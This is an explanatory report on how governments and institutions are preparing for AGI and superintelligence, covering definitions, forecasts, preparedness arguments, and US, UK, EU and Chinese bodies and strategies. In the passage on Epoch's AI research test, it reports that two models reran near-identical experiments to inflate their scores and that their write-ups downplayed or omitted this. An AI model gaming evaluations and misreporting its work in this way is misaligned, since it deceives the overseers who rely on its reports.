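# How governments and institutions are preparing for AGI and superhuman AI, and the public funding it would attract

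## The terms, the actors and the tools a government has

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Experts disagree about when either will arrive, and a few think AGI is already here. Still, in the past few years some governments have started to prepare by opening institutes to test AI models, appointing officials to coordinate policy and putting public money into computing centres. Most ministries know far less about advanced AI systems than the handful of private companies that build them.

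### Where AGI begins

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) adopted the working definition of AGI above in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a study for RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations. They wrote the study to persuade the European Commission to order a preparedness plan. The definition covers only "cognitive" tasks, so a system can qualify without being able to do physical labour. "Economically useful" limits the test to work that somebody would pay for, and "most" means that a system can fail at many tasks and still qualify.

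Other definitions set different thresholds. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which arguably includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts nominated by 30 governments and several international bodies, defines AGI as a system that can do all or almost all cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind uses levels based on how general a system is and what share of people it outperforms. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult, using a psychological theory of human mental abilities.

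Negele and colleagues sort the competing thresholds into four milestones: AI that matches people at AI research, at science in general, at cognitive work across the economy, and at all work, including physical work. They suggest that AI could reach them in roughly that order, since progress tends to be fastest where success is easy to check and training data are easy to generate. If they are right, different parts of a government will have reason to act at different times. A security service worried about automated AI research (AI systems developing better AI systems) could face that problem well before a labour ministry sees anything unusual in the employment figures.

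Results from 2025 show how hard it is to fix the boundary. Negele and colleagues report that by the end of that year, AI models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematics Olympiad, ranked among the world's top competitive programmers and outperformed human doctors on some diagnostic benchmarks. Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, could sometimes do software work that would take a junior engineer hours.

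Some AI models struggled to run small businesses. When Anthropic put Claude in charge of a vending machine, Claude could not run it reliably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which excelled at difficult mathematics exams, failed in peculiar ways when it had to sell T-shirts online. Models have improved since, so these failures are a poor guide to what AI can do today, but they show how widely a system's performance can vary between tasks.

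AI models do best where data are plentiful and the right answer is easy to recognise, and worse where the work depends on experience that nobody has written down. Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier". A definition of AGI that depends on the word "most" cannot settle how close such a model is to AGI without a list of tasks to count. Nobody has agreed on that list or on how much each task should weigh, so a government that waits for a clear announcement that AGI has arrived may never get one.

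Negele and colleagues describe superintelligence as a hypothetical class of systems, potentially beyond human oversight, and find its definitions sparser and less concrete than those of AGI. Developers have adopted it as a goal anyway. Meta has its Superintelligence Labs, and another company calls itself Safe Superintelligence. For a state, the practical difference between AGI and superintelligence is oversight. Officials can hope to check the work of a system about as capable as their own experts, but it is much less clear how they would check one far more capable than any expert they could hire.

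### The American change of name

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump made this vocabulary harder to use by signing Executive Order 14434, which directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (October 2026) that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged and applies only as far as the law permits.

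The order defines Super Intelligence using the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which roughly covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. A program that recommends films therefore counts as Super Intelligence. The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a new legal definition to go before Congress.

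Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" and that the order cites no other consultation. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop.

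"Superintelligence" was already the usual word for AI far beyond human ability. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out before the signing that Trump was taking over an existing term of art. The federal term for all AI, "Super Intelligence", differs from the older word only by a space and two capitals. *Newsweek* spelled the new official term as one word in a headline, and so did the International Association of Privacy Professionals in its summary of the order.

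A third meaning comes from Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw superintelligence, as Allison Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applies the word to any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and to any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition is close to what most researchers would call AGI. So in Washington, nearly the same word can refer to a film recommender, a machine about as able as a person, or a machine more able than any person.

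Some of the confusion is only inconsistent wording. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department web page that calls an initiative on the AI supply chain its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that meet or come close to the high standard "superintelligence" used to imply. The change also creates a problem for lawyers. Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, warns that organisations will have to manage two sets of terms, which may cover the same systems in one setting and different ones in another.

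The risk is more serious for anyone who follows public funding. The Department of Energy recently announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". By Giella's count, half of the 12 Office of Science projects on the list still have "AI" in their names, and one of them is about methods of separating materials. The department was funding AI tools in laboratories, but a reader who took the label literally would conclude that the government had begun to fund superintelligence. Under the new name, a federal budget line for SI may have nothing to do with AGI.

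### Who builds the models, and who knows about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available ones come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The wider group of major AI companies is not much larger. Trump posted two pages of the document "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence" on social media, and the second page has his signature and those of six company leaders. According to Stanciuc, the six were executives from those three companies, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips.

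Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or alter them. The best of these are some months behind the American frontier. Europe produces few leading models. Negele and colleagues cite a count of notable models from 2024 in which 40 were American, 15 Chinese and three European, excluding those from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. They put about 75% of the world's AI compute (the chips and processing power that train and run models) in the United States and about 5% in Europe. These figures date from 2025 or earlier, but they help to explain why so few places can build a frontier model.

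This concentration leaves governments dependent on the companies for information. An official can buy access to a public model and try it like any other customer, but cannot see how the developer trained the model, what its staff found in their own tests, or what the next model can do. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Open-weight models are easier to inspect because a ministry can download one and examine its internals, but they are less capable than the most advanced models, which governments most need to understand.

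Forecasts have the same weakness. The heads of AI companies tend to expect AGI sooner than other experts do. Negele and colleagues note that these people have commercial reasons to predict this, but also that they have unusually good knowledge of upcoming models and anticipated past jumps in capability comparatively well. Officials therefore cannot safely accept or ignore their forecasts. Countries without a frontier AI company are in a worse position, because they depend on foreign firms and outside researchers even to judge whether a technical claim is true. Many of the German scientists best qualified to advise Berlin, for example, work in Silicon Valley or for other countries' AI institutes.

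A government can acquire some of this knowledge by hiring researchers and testing models itself. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from much of the usual civil-service hiring and pay rules, and the institute recruited well-known researchers within three months of its founding in 2023. It has also obtained wide access to test leading American models, though such access generally depends on the developer's consent unless a law requires it.

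### What preparation means

Preparing for AGI is different from regulating the AI products on sale now. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the best-known example of such regulation, bans some uses, puts duties on high-risk ones and sets obligations for "general-purpose AI models". That category has a much lower bar than AGI. It includes any model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, even one that could not do a day's paid work.

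Preparing for AGI is also different from using AI in public offices. A tax authority that installs a chatbot may serve people faster, but it still hasn't worked out what happens to tax revenue if AI takes over most office jobs. A rough test is whether a measure would be just as useful if AI stopped improving tomorrow. The chatbot and rules for software used in hiring would be, while a plan for mass automation would lose most of its purpose. The distinction isn't always clear. Defending a power grid against AI-run cyberattacks is worth doing today and may matter more later, and Negele and colleagues count the ability to spread AI through government and business as part of a country's competitive position.

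Preparedness can be divided into three parts. A government must be able to see what frontier AI can do and where it is heading. It needs resources, or control over some part of the supply chain, that give it a say in what happens. And its plans must be coherent and properly funded. Each part can fail separately. A state with poor information may miss the moment when a dangerous capability appears. One with good information but no leverage can do little about what it sees. A state with both may still scatter its effort across ministries that do not talk to each other. Political scientists call much of this state capacity, the ability to understand a matter, decide on it and carry out the decision.

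### The instruments

The tools themselves are mostly old ones, familiar from medicines, banking, nuclear power and war. A government can do the following.

- It can assign responsibility, as Trump did when he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
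- It can test models, using evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.
- It can review releases, either by asking developers for an early look at a model or by forbidding its release until an authority approves.
- It can plan for emergencies, settling in advance who acts, and with what legal powers, if an AI system does serious harm or slips out of its operators' control.
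- It can fund research, computing centres or safety work that private investors would not pay for, or not on the same scale.
- It can own or control the companies, through shareholdings, the terms of its contracts or outright nationalisation.
- It can tax and redistribute, so that households still have an income if AI does the work they now live on.
- It can negotiate with other states over limits, inspections and warnings.

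Most serious proposals combine several of these, and the main disagreement is often over how strictly to enforce them. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

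The Trump administration has so far chosen lighter versions of the same tools. Its June 2026 review scheme is voluntary. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency measures new models against a secret benchmark, and participating developers may ask whether a model still in development is likely to count as a frontier model. The administration is also sceptical of international rules. On 23 September 2026, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could constrain innovation.

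## The case for preparing before AGI arrives, and the objections

Advocates of early preparation rely on four premises: (1) AGI could arrive in less time than a government needs to build institutions; (2) its effects would be large and fast; (3) some measures work only if taken before it arrives; and (4) waiting for certainty is worse than acting early. Someone who doubts the first two can still accept the fourth, at least for inexpensive measures.

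### Whether there is time

Institutions take years to build. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. In between, ChatGPT appeared and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Treaties often take longer. The first premise therefore holds if there is a real chance of AGI within five or ten years. Negele and colleagues consider it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), an account of a roundtable at the US Capitol, also cites sceptics who expect AGI in ten to twenty years, and others who think the idea is too incoherent or too distant to deserve policymakers' attention now.

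Participants at that roundtable recalled that AGI forecasts have a poor record, with wild expectations going back to the start of the field. But the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of recent predictions and found that most underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

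Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

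Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks and revenue, where progress is easy to measure. Todd and other forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right. Some people also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence in 2027. Two of its creators compared it with events and found that progress on the measurable items was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later raised that figure to 75% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

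Automating AI research is probably the quickest route to AGI, but current models look much less capable there. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. It then compared the results with a recent human invention whose paper neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes.

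OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much Sol's technique slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to raise their scores by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's omitted it. Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still fell short of the original method. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating the field, though they call recent progress exceptionally fast.

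AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone, and this seems to be happening. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate is very uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

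That assessment led some forecasters to shorten their timelines considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect 2027 to bring an AI researcher that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team. The most bullish of them had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029. Forecasts that shift so much after one partly redacted assessment are a poor basis for naming a year, but the first premise doesn't depend on one. Todd's scores make it hard to rule out AGI within a decade, although it is also hard to insist that AGI is months away after Epoch's test. A government that needs five years to build something has reason to start in either case.

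### A century in a decade

The best-known argument that AGI's effects would be large and fast comes from the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They ask the reader to imagine the scientific and technological advances of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. But people would not think faster, and courts and parliaments would not meet more often. The danger, in their view, is that officials would have to make more decisions with less time for each.

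They think AI could bring about such a decade because human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort available from AI systems grows about 25-fold. Each year, developers get roughly ten times as much work out of a given amount of computing power, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI does as much as all human researchers combined, the total grows rapidly.

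To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast for a decade, effort must first jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of roughly 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after AI matches human researchers. It increases about ten-million-fold in total, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

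Research also needs laboratories, patients and time, and no amount of thinking makes a drug trial finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged, and that abundant AI labour would design much better experiments. This is plausible, but their result depends heavily on the form of the model. In a footnote, they test a less favourable version in which extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can only run one after another. The same ten-million-fold increase then yields growth of 19.6% a year against the 15% they need, before they allow for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear.

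Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, challenge the premise on different grounds in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and diffusion, which is the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that diffusion is the slow part. Factories took decades to profit from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work along with the motors. Safety rules, liability and old habits will similarly slow the adoption of AI in hospitals and banks, however capable the models become. They have since stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and they expect AI to change a great deal over decades.

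So far the economy looks more like their account than like an explosion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that when Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, the best two scored 65% on average. They add that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* applies the same thinking to strategy. It argues that the contest with China will look more like a marathon to spread AI through the economy than the sprint to reach AGI first that American security officials picture.

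Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment within months, and labour ministries may well have decades to prepare. It is less reassuring about research and misuse. An AI company can use a new model on its own code immediately, without persuading a regulator or customer. A hospital system has to adopt AI widely before patients benefit, but one capable group with one model could attack a power grid, so security services have much less time to prepare for misuse.

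### What later AI could not fix

Even if AGI does arrive soon, a government might do best to wait and let the AI do the planning. If superintelligence reliably pursues the goals people intend, it will draft better laws than any ministry, and if it doesn't, the laws won't matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the case for waiting on some problems. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find in large numbers, for example, and would leave most of the work on nanotechnology for later.

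Other problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A faction could use moderately capable AI to seize a state, and that faction would then control any superintelligence built afterwards. In other cases, the chance to act passes before more advanced AI arrives. States are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiating a treaty, training officials and replacing a bad leader all take years, and more capable AI might not shorten that by much.

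MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so both could agree today to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to agree. However, the loser would have to hold a vastly stronger rival to its promise, and they admit that making such commitments credible is very hard.

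The time-lag argument is stronger, partly because it applies to routine administration. Civil servants doing sensitive work in Washington and London cannot easily use the best models that any member of the public can buy, because procurement and secrecy rules stand in the way. Changing the rules and training staff takes time, and a minister cannot benefit from excellent AI advice if the department has no lawful way to ask for it.

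Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen shocks, over plans built around superintelligence. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience would also help a country to compete. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the wrong preparation does damage. If a government limits powerful AI to a few licensed companies for fear of superintelligence, and AI turns out to be ordinary, it will have needlessly concentrated power and created single points of failure.

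That objection is strong against some measures but hardly applies to others. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose forecasts they reject, and both sides agreed that governments must build the capacity to track what the AI industry is doing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want this. The main disagreement is over restrictions and grand bargains, which make sense only if one country or company could pull abruptly ahead of the rest.

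### The price of waiting

Waiting has something to be said for it. A ministry that waits keeps its money and learns more, and governments treat most new technologies this way. The choice can be written as a sum. Let c be the cost of a measure, L the loss it would prevent if AGI came early, b its value if AGI did not, and p the probability that AGI comes early. The expected gain from acting now is

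p × L + (1 − p) × b − c

If c is large and b is small, the answer depends on p, and a government may prefer to wait until it knows p better. But the evidence may come late or never reach the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a series of modest advances could pass without anyone raising an alarm. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. However, the companies hold the data needed to tell when that point is reached. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing to be insufficient as developers have more to lose from openness. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could publish little of its best evidence about the company.

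A no-regret measure avoids the problem because it is worth taking whether or not AGI arrives soon. Both L and b are larger than c, so the gain is positive for every value of p, and people who disagree about dates can still agree to act. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a RAND study (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), surveys existing strategy documents and sets out six archetypal strategies that the United States could follow. It ends with several no-regret steps that a country without a settled direction could take as the first foundations of a full strategy.

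The experts at the Capitol roundtable converged on the same approach. The options that the Federation of American Scientists drew from their discussion include independent testing of models, wargames, trusted channels for information from developers, and a government-wide coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The hub fits this approach less well than the wargames do. A wargame is easy to defend on any forecast, but a new hub needs staff, money and powers that other agencies will want to keep, and a sceptic could reasonably regret having built it if AI progress stalled.

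Wargames are a modest form of preparation that mainly takes up officials' time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants face a scenario that is both an acute crisis for American security and a sign of larger changes to come. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present courses of action, and the group recommends one to the president. If AGI never comes, the participants will still have practised for a severe cyberattack or a confrontation with China, so the benefit plausibly outweighs the time spent. A badly chosen scenario could train them for the wrong crisis, but running another exercise with a different scenario would remedy that.

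The costly case is a crash programme, a large, fast, state-funded effort to build AGI. As a hypothetical illustration, the programme costs $100 billion, and its computing centres are still worth $60 billion to ordinary science if AGI does not come early. With a 10% chance of early AGI, the programme would have to prevent $460 billion of losses in that event to break even. With a 50% chance, it would have to prevent $140 billion. Whether the programme is worth funding again depends on p, the chance of early AGI, which Todd's scores and Epoch's test do not settle.

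L could even be negative. A state that races for AGI may push its rivals to race harder, and MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that such competition rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions. Many at the Capitol roundtable were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI". A government could still choose one, but it would be betting public money on a forecast that it would have to defend to voters who may not share it.

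## Who is responsible: task forces, committees and national strategies

No single ministry can manage advanced AI. Suppose a developer tells the US Commerce Department on a Monday that its next model can break into industrial control systems, and that it plans to release the model on Friday. Commerce has people who can test the model, but the intelligence agencies know which foreign groups would want it, the Department of Energy deals with the utilities those groups might attack, and the Pentagon may want to use the model itself. Each department could reasonably want a different decision about the release, and only someone with authority over all of them can settle it by Friday.

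Slower changes also affect several ministries at once. If AI starts to replace office workers, the finance ministry will lose income tax while the education ministry is still training students for disappearing jobs. Each may assume that another ministry is in charge.

Central control has drawbacks. Presidents and prime ministers have little time, and their staff know less about medicines or banking than the regulators for those fields. A central office may also want good news about an industry it is promoting. It therefore makes sense to leave most AI policy with the departments and have the centre handle urgent decisions and disputes. That only works if somebody at the centre can overrule a department and has a reason to act before a crisis.

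### The American plan and the Pentagon's committee

The current American strategy is *Winning the Race*, better known as the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. It lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Many aim to speed up the building and use of AI through quicker permits for data centres, fewer rules, and exports of American systems to allies. AGI does not appear in any of the headings, but the plan gives the Commerce Department's testing centre the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

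The actions are recommendations. A White House plan can steer agencies, but only Congress can appropriate money or put new legal duties on companies. On 14 January 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan with Kratsios as the only witness. According to the hearing's charter, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), one purpose was to prepare legislation renewing the National AI Initiative Act, the law under which agencies coordinate their AI research.

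Congress has named AGI in its instructions to the armed forces. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must forecast how frontier models and other possible routes to AGI will develop, assess what rival states are doing, and write policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee closes at the end of that year.

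The deputy secretary runs the Pentagon from day to day, so the committee's leaders can carry out much of what they decide. But their authority is limited to the department. They could decide how the armed forces would use an AGI-level system, but not whether a company releases one to the public or what happens to people who lose their jobs because of it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a body with a wider remit, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, days after six company leaders signed a voluntary White House accord on safety. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, roughly the federal government's HR department. Fortune's *Trump names national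 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

All four have useful powers in their own jobs. For example, Ferguson's commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, and Clayton can direct the intelligence agencies to look into a question. The Force itself is a coordinating body, and would need new legislation or an existing presidential emergency power to fine a company or block a release.

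The Super Intelligence Force's first task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Trump's announcement, quoted at length in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The announcement also tells it to protect Americans' interests. It will also run the government's contacts with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), reported that it must also determine what the federal government's responsibility for AI is. Another summary of the *Journal*'s reporting, Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), gives only the narrower purpose of preventing overregulation in its headline.

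Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the Force's purpose more cautiously. At a press conference in Athens, a reporter asked him whether the government had a duty to stop AI companies from building systems that could threaten humanity. Rubio replied that the administration had set up a process, and that officials needed to understand the benefits and dangers before deciding what part regulation should play. He added that they had to move fast, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). The Force's name covers every kind of AI, so this exchange is the clearest sign that the Force is meant to consider AI beyond human level.

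The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and adopted its charter. As Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, that started a 120-day window, which closes on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
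- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- model control and accountability

The third area is the most relevant to AGI because it could include AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. However, people close to the administration's AI policy will oversee the assessment of the risks, because Trump's January 2025 order establishing the council made his science adviser and his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency its co-chairs.

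*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders have divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents, and Kupor is starting with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

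The Force's most concrete result so far came on 3 December, when the six companies behind the accord agreed dates for carrying out the accord's pledges, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary. The last of the dates is 31 January 2027, twelve days before the Force's deadline, so Clayton and his colleagues will have some evidence about whether voluntary pledges work before they advise Trump on whether to rely on them.

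They may find it hard to agree on that advice. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes two camps inside the administration. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also sits on the Force, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews run from the Commerce Department. Michael and the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. The Force brings the two camps together, which is better than each making policy in its own department. But Clayton cannot overrule a fellow cabinet member, and a serious dispute would still have to go to Wiles or Trump.

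Kupor told Curi that AI regulation might be divided among the federal agencies. This would suit ordinary products, since a medicines regulator is better placed than an intelligence chief to judge a diagnostic tool, but it would suit frontier models less well because the same model can give medical advice, write software and help with hacking. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, notes that Clayton may instead let the leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This is an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public regulator.

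Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This probably gets technical findings to decision-makers sooner, which is a main purpose of central ownership, but it also raises concerns about the testing centre's independence. If a model the White House wants to promote does badly in a test, an informal reporting line leaves little record of who saw the result or what they asked the testers to do about it.

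### Britain and the European Union

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Under British constitutional practice, a Cabinet committee's decisions have the same authority as those of the full Cabinet, and all ministers must support them. If the business and defence secretaries disagree about an AI model, the committee can settle the dispute in one meeting.

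The committee can bind departments, but the government would need an act of Parliament to bind companies. In his announcement, Burnham warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, which is the danger that automated AI research poses. He also called for an international agreement on human control, the proposed Manchester Compact, so the committee's first large task may be diplomatic.

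The European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither Clayton nor Burnham's committee has comparable powers. But national security remains the responsibility of the 27 member states, so no EU institution can give orders to the intelligence services or armed forces that would have to deal with a dangerous model.

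Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's strategies do not match the stakes of AGI. They want the Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report as the start of a common plan. The Commission has ordered similar reports before, and in 2024 it received one on competitiveness from Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, and one on civil and military preparedness from Sauli Niinistö, a former Finnish president. Such a report can give 27 governments a shared account of a problem that none of them is responsible for, though they remain free to ignore it.

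In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told a budget conference that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, whereas negotiators of the current EU budget had expected this around 2050. Dozens of scientists later asked her to retract the claim, after it emerged that the Commission had based it on statements by the heads of AI companies. This is a good argument for the preparedness report, because if the Commission had its own assessment of AGI timelines, its president would not have to rely on the industry's.

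The Commission's main strategy since then, *Apply AI*, published in October 2025, is mostly about getting European businesses and public services to use the technology, though it also includes an initiative to support frontier models. Using AI more widely would help Europe's economy, but it would not give the Commission a plan for responding if a foreign company announced AGI.

### China

Chinese policy puts even more weight on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They set adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the programme. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency,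 coordinates the work.

These targets have force because provincial officials in China compete to meet national goals, and the state can direct public banks, state-owned companies and government purchasing towards them without passing a new law. Provinces may also build computing centres that nobody needs, or count trivial uses of AI to reach a percentage target. Adoption is easier to measure than readiness for AGI, so this system is likely to produce much more adoption than readiness.

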